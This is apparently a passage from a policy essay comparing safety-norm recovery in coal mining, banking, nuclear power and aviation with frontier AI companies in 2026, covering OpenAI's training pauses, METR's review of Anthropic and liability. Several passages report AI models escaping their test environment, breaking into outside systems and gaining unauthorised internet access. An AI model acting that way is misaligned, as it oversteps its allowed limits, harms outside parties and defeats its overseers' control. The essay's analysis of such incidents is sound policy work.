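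On 18 August OpenAI confirmed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

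OpenAI also said that it now isolates risky work more strictly and monitors models throughout training whenever they use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors, an expense that suggests the company wanted more than good publicity.

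Four days before OpenAI confirmed its pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down because of one of its own thresholds while its closest rival continued. Neither of OpenAI's August statements mentions the clause about careless rivals that it had added to its framework in 2025.

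By the test set out earlier, this counts as evidence of recovery, with large reservations. The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Altman said he still expected to release a new model soon, and that the delay would affect later ones. OpenAI did not hold Astra back for long either. By October, people were using GPT-6 Astra to decode historical ciphers, according to AFP. OpenAI has not published the schedule it would otherwise have followed, so outsiders cannot tell how much time it gave up.

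The company also had several reasons to pause. It had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused, but he considered the effort legitimate. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company paused a training run for safety or because it had gone badly, and some readers quoted by Liu wondered whether companies might start using safety as an excuse.

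OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The company had announced stronger isolation only weeks earlier, so the August controls had not been enough. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the resumption to 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, saying it had barred internet access when training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) calls the change a security overhaul.

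OpenAI twice stopped training after a failure and fixed something before continuing. A working safety norm operates this way, and no frontier company was known to have done as much before August. Many coal mines did the same after a fatal accident, but their caution wore off within a few years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed delay, whether companies take that time by choice or because they have to.

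### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has not announced a comparable pause, but it has let outsiders look more closely at its work. In autumn 2026 it gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to internal data on the pace of its research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

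METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that Anthropic had understated this acceleration. An invited evaluator that publicly disagrees with the company is a much better check than the favourable reviews that audit firms once gave each other. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also has no power to make Anthropic change anything.

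Five days later Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Meeting the threshold could have forced it to stop under the 2023 policy, but the rewritten policy did not by itself require a pause.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also noted that it had dropped its pause commitment in February. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

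Anthropic's own documents and METR's findings give the statement a sound basis. It is less useful for comparing companies, since OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research and Anthropic has let an evaluator publish unwelcome conclusions about it. The statement may have had more force than most criticism because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can lose investment if carelessness damages its reputation, even when no regulator penalizes it.

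Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies' strongest models were safe to release at all, and that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

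Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from people who would misuse it. It offers much less protection against a model that acts on its own, and Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Delaying a release also does not slow the race if the company uses the unreleased model to build the next one.

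## What restored norms across the cases, and whether it is present in frontier AI

OpenAI first paused its training in August 2026, which is too recent to show whether the change will last. The older industries have had decades, so they are a better guide to what makes a recovery last. In the table, banking counts as two cases because income checks and capital have different histories.

| Case | What eroded | Trigger | Enforcer | Result | How long it lasted |
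|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Proving a launch safe before flying | *Challenger*, 1986 | NASA itself | Some reforms worked, then lapsed | About 10 years |
| Coal mine accidents | Precautions such as ventilation and rock dust | Farmington, 1968; Upper Big Branch, 2010 | Federal inspectors | Far fewer deaths per miner | Still holding in 2025 |
| Black lung | Control of mine dust | Farmington, 1968 | The same inspectors, relying on operators' samples | Recovery, then relapse | About 25 years |
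| Drug manufacturing | Honest production records | Generics scandal, 1989; Ranbaxy, 2005–13 | FDA | Bribery declined, faked records continued | No lasting recovery in record-keeping |
| Mortgage lending | Checking borrowers' income | Financial crisis, 2008 | Regulators, loan buyers and borrowers' lawsuits | Recovery | About 15 years so far |
| Bank capital | Holding enough capital | Financial crisis, 2008 | Bank regulators | Recovery at the largest banks, weaker rules for mid-sized ones | About 15 years so far at the largest |
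| Auditing | Not signing without evidence | Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | The audit inspectorate (PCAOB) | Better audits at first, uneven since | Unclear after 20 years |
| Nuclear power | Careful operation and shared lessons (partly a new norm) | Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, backed by the NRC | Far fewer automatic shutdowns | Over 40 years, with a serious lapse at Davis-Besse |
| Chemicals | Limiting pollution and accidents | Bhopal, 1984 | A trade association | Pollution fell no faster; possibly fewer accidents | No clear effect in later studies |

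Norms recovered and still looked sound in the mid-2020s in four of the nine cases: coal mine accidents, mortgage lending, capital at the largest banks, and nuclear power.

### Five possible explanations

All nine cases began with a disaster or a scandal. The next table rates four other conditions that might explain why some recoveries lasted. The ratings are judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended, which makes it tempting to find a condition wherever there was a recovery.

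| Case | Outsider could stop work | Shared fate | Measure hard to game | Costly liability | Lasting recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine accidents | Yes | Weak | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mortgage lending | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Capital at the largest banks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing since 2002 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
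| Drug records | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Black lung | Yes | Weak | No | No | No |
| Space Shuttle | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chemicals | No | Yes | No | No | No |

A disaster can start a reform, but it doesn't determine how the reform turns out, and the worst disaster didn't lead to the best recovery. The nuclear industry changed far more after Three Mile Island, which gave people nearby only small doses of radiation, than the chemical industry did after Bhopal, which killed thousands. Bhopal was in India, which may have made it seem remote to American plant managers. Some firms also became more careful without a disaster. Standards at drug factories stopped slipping after an inspection, and auditors reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls after inspectors criticised their audits.

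The cases give more support to an outside enforcer that can stop work, which looks close to necessary for a lasting recovery but not sufficient. Every lasting recovery had one, at least in part, while the Shuttle programme and the chemical industry's Responsible Care did not. But an enforcer does little good if it doesn't use its power. MSHA could have pulled miners out of Upper Big Branch, the FDA let Ranbaxy keep selling drugs for years, and the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed.

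Shared fate explains the least about why norms recovered. Chemical companies and audit firms each had a common reputation to protect, but neither group policed itself well. In the nuclear industry, a 1975 change in the law made every operator help pay for a major accident at any other plant (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Utilities still rarely told each other about safety problems in the four years between that change and Three Mile Island.

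A shared reputation can even give companies a reason to hide things. After the accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle, according to Trout, and they did.

The clearest difference between the cases where norms recovered and those where they didn't is whether there was a safety measure that firms could not easily game. Coal operators could not hide deaths, but they could lower their dust readings by hanging the sampling pump in clean air. Foreign drug factories usually knew when an inspector was coming, so they could prepare. Even the better measures missed some problems. Capital ratios did not reflect Silicon Valley Bank's losses on bonds, and reactor shutdown figures did not reveal the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

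Liability fits the cases nearly as well, if it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm. Companies that buy mortgages have reason to care about income checks, because they can lose a foreclosure case if one is missing. Bribery of drug reviewers seems to have declined after Congress introduced lifetime bans for individuals. Prosecutors charged no executives in the Ranbaxy case, and faked records kept turning up at other companies afterward.

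### The two closest comparisons

Banking and mining differ in so many ways that almost anything could explain why one did better. Two pairs of cases are more alike.

Accidents and black lung occur in the same mines, under the same inspectors and often the same managers. They differ in how visible the harm is and in who pays for it. The delay before black lung appears both hides the disease and lets a company avoid paying for it, so the coal case alone can't show which difference matters more.

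MSHA's November 2026 proposal might eventually help separate them. If inspectors' samples alone could lead to a citation, operators would find it harder to manipulate the measure, while the same people would still pay for the disease. But the silica limit would become stricter at the same time, and the result would take decades to appear on X-rays.

The nuclear and chemical industries each set up their own safety programme after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear companies also faced a regulator that could close a plant, checks on actual performance and a financial penalty for bad grades. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had none of these. Only the measure and the liability differ clearly in both pairs, so they are the most likely of the five explanations. The one favourable study of Responsible Care adds a little support, because it concerned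 serious accidents, which are hard to hide, rather than pollution.

### Limiting Boeing's output

In most of these cases the regulator could fine a firm or stop its work, with little in between. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took a middle course after a panel flew off a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-air in January 2024. On 24 January it announced that it would not let Boeing expand production of the jet, and it held output to 38 a month (FAA, 2024). *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (FAA, 2024) reports that inspectors found faults in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled parts, and that senior officials met the company every week to review its performance figures. After further reviews the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025), and it reached 47 in summer 2026. Unlike a one-off fine, a binding limit on output costs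 a company money every month until the regulator is satisfied, and the regulator can lift it in steps. It is harder to say how much the limit improved Boeing's work. Newsday notes that in 2024 Boeing built far fewer jets than the limit allowed, because of investigations and a strike, so the limit itself cost it little that year. Boeing reports 30 to 40 per cent less rework on 737 fuselages from Wichita since it bought the plant there, according to *Boeing leaders discuss production gains and rate plans ahead of air shows* (Crowe, 2026), but new ownership may explain part of that. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could increase production again.

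### What nine cases cannot show

With only nine cases, a pattern could appear by luck. If none of the five conditions mattered, and each had an even chance of matching the result in any one case, there would still be about a 38 per cent chance that at least one matched in seven or more of the nine.

Famous cases are also overrepresented. Industries that had a disaster, an investigation and a new law leave good records, so people study them. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 because they are well documented, and concede that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. An industry that let a norm slip and quietly restored it, perhaps without any of the five conditions, would probably not appear in the table.

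Technology also changed while the norms did. Surface mining made coal mining safer on average, but mining thinner underground seams put more silica in the air. These changes, rather than measurement or liability, may explain part of the gap between accidents and black lung.

There is also usually no record of what would have happened otherwise. The studies of audit inspections and of surprise visits to Indian drug factories partly address this problem, and both found a difference. The evidence that inspections matter, especially unannounced ones, is therefore better than the evidence for shared fate or personal liability, which comes mostly from case histories.

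### The five conditions in frontier AI

Frontier AI has had an alarming incident but no disaster comparable to those in the table. Barkett and colleagues describe how OpenAI's models combined several security flaws to escape their test environment in the July 2026 break-ins. OpenAI's two pauses and the White House accord followed within three months.

If caution fades at AI companies as it did in coal mines, most of it will be gone sometime between 2028 and 2031. Caution also faded after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when regulators dropped a plan for stricter capital rules before it took effect. The accord's deadlines for internal safety teams, outside auditors and board committees are useful because people whose job is to check a company's safeguards will keep doing it after the news coverage stops, as long as the company keeps paying them.

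The enforcer is only partly in place. The US government can take a model off the market but has not said what standard it applies. California's fines are too small to matter to the largest companies, and the European Union's power to fine AI companies began only in August 2026.

In principle, a regulator could impose a limit like the one on Boeing by capping the computing power a company uses for training, or withholding permission for its next model, until the company had fixed a list of known faults. The regulator would need legal authority, inspectors and a way to tell when the faults had been fixed. RAND, which compared seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries, warns that very strict security rules could shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness. It also questions whether self-regulation is adequate.

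The leading companies share a reputation to some extent. Trout expects that a catastrophe caused by one company would turn the public and governments against all of them, and that each is tempted to cut corners because its rivals would bear much of the damage. Even well-intentioned companies could release a dangerous model. If six companies each have a model too dangerous to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging its own model safe, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing what they know before any of them acts.

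It helps that there are so few frontier AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, fewer than the utilities in INPO and far fewer than the chemical companies. But utilities traditionally faced little competition, while AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. AI companies also have to be careful about competition law, since an agreement to slow down could look like a cartel. The industry already has a safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

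The condition AI most clearly lacks is a safety measure that companies cannot easily game. AI has no equivalent of the death count in mines, and companies mostly choose the tests for their own models. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a good score describes one component, while accidents come from the whole system of software, people and incentives around it. Abilities also change so fast that what an audit before release must measure keeps changing, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), and experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in a drug trial or an aircraft.

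Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR could contradict Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic had let it see internal data. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to judge frontier models largely by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. They want evaluators to have independent funding, the power to publish their findings, and access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of both the FAA and the industry.

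Boeing's recent history suggests a way to test whether a company's own checks are reliable. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns doing the final safety checks on new jets. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA let Boeing do all the checks again in July 2026, after the two had reached similar findings for months. An AI company and an outside evaluator could also alternate checks, but comparing their results would tell them less, because they would lack an established standard like the FAA's for an airworthy jet. If both used the same poor test, their results would agree but be wrong.

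Legal liability may do little to deter the largest AI accidents. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the failures seen so far, such as false information or copyright claims. The same policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for any one company. Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, but a smaller developer might not be able to. Once the damage exceeds a company's assets, any further damage costs the company nothing. If a company with $20 billion in assets caused $200 billion of harm, other people would bear at least 90 per cent of the loss.

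Trout proposes making AI companies buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they own together, as nuclear utilities do. Joint ownership may be the important part, because the utilities already had liability cover from a conventional insurer before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident.

A government might also rescue a company it considered essential. Regulators have hesitated to act against a factory that made a scarce cancer drug and against one of only four audit firms large enough to audit the biggest companies. Personal liability is weaker still. The California, New York and EU laws fine companies, and none has anything like the lifetime ban that a convicted drug executive faces.

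### How far industrial history applies to AI

All these comparisons are useful only if AI companies behave enough like mines, banks and power stations. Kroll and colleagues think they do. They reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety for it, and argue that before most disasters somebody knew about the danger and the organisation failed to act. The warnings at Thiokol and, reportedly, at OpenAI fit that description.

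Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to follow older patterns, but they are less worried. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They write that mining, meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation all had races to the bottom on safety, and that each race ended once regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. They think there will be time to do the same with AI, because companies adopt new technology slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

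Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that caution benefits companies commercially. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and is now the leader, whereas Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive launch and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is a fair point about products whose failures everyone can see and trace to one company. They themselves contrast self-driving cars with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the companies have caused and regulators have been slow to act. The same contrast exists in mining, where explosions are easier than black lung to see and to trace to one company.

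There are two objections to Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. First, ordinary regulation was slow. Congress passed the Coal Act 62 years after the Monongah explosion, and many thousands of miners died in between. Second, they assume that risk comes mainly from using AI systems, not from developing them. The models that broke into outside systems in July 2026 were still being tested, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented the break-ins. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that better computer security is the right answer, as it would be for human hackers.

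Slow regulation does more harm when products change quickly. MSHA took ten years after its 2014 dust rule to set a separate limit on silica, but the rock being mined changed little in that time. If officials need two years to write a rule and companies build a much stronger model every six months, the rule will be four models out of date when it takes effect. Frontier AI companies also have less experience to draw on. Boeing had built 737s for five decades before the MAX crashes, while none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, as Barkett and colleagues note.

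Barkett and colleagues raise a deeper objection to relying on past cases. After each of the disasters they studied, investigators could establish what had gone wrong and the industry could change. A large enough AI failure might do irreparable damage, or be so hard to reconstruct that nobody learned from it. All nine recoveries and attempted recoveries in the table followed a disaster or scandal that the industry survived, so they offer no guidance about a failure that an industry does not survive.

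The July incident gives some reason for hope on this point, because it was small enough to survive and clear enough for OpenAI to publish a report on it the next month. Smaller failures may continue to provide warning before a large one, but this isn't guaranteed, and warning might not be enough. NASA had years of warnings from the O-rings before it lost Challenger.

Barkett and colleagues admit that the weakening of AI companies' policies could be either drift or honest learning. They suggest that companies that are learning would change their rules when new safety information arrives, while companies that are drifting would loosen them when a competitor makes a move. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic changed its testing schedule in 2024 because the old one had made its tests worse, and OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 after a security failure, both of which look like learning.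 But the clauses that let a company lower its safeguards if a rival has none are explicitly about competition, and Anthropic cited both competition and what it had learned from its tests when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

Rivalry between countries played little part in most of the older cases. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will force governments to neglect AI safety, because a country that allows careless use will suffer most of the accidents itself. They point out that nuclear weapons led to an arms race but nuclear power never did. Their argument works for a faulty medical system, but less well for a model that can break into computers anywhere, since the victims may be in another country. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a government might knowingly tolerate accidents at home so that its own industry could win.

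Regulators have some power over foreign companies that want to sell in their market. The FDA can inspect Indian drug factories because the owners want to sell to Americans, and the EU can set terms for American AI companies in the same way. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe has less reason to comply. Controlling the supply of advanced chips may work better. Many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies worldwide, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so a few governments could in principle slow everyone down. This works only while the best models continue to need enormous amounts of computing power, which the paper assumes they will.

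Simpson and colleagues see a role for voluntary industry bodies, which can use the companies' own expertise and don't have to wait for a law. They draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and address their recommendations to national regulators as well as the industry. The nuclear record supports involving both, since Peach Bottom's reactors shut down only when the NRC ordered it. A utility would also probably lose its insurance if it left INPO, while a company would face no comparable penalty for leaving the Frontier Model Forum.
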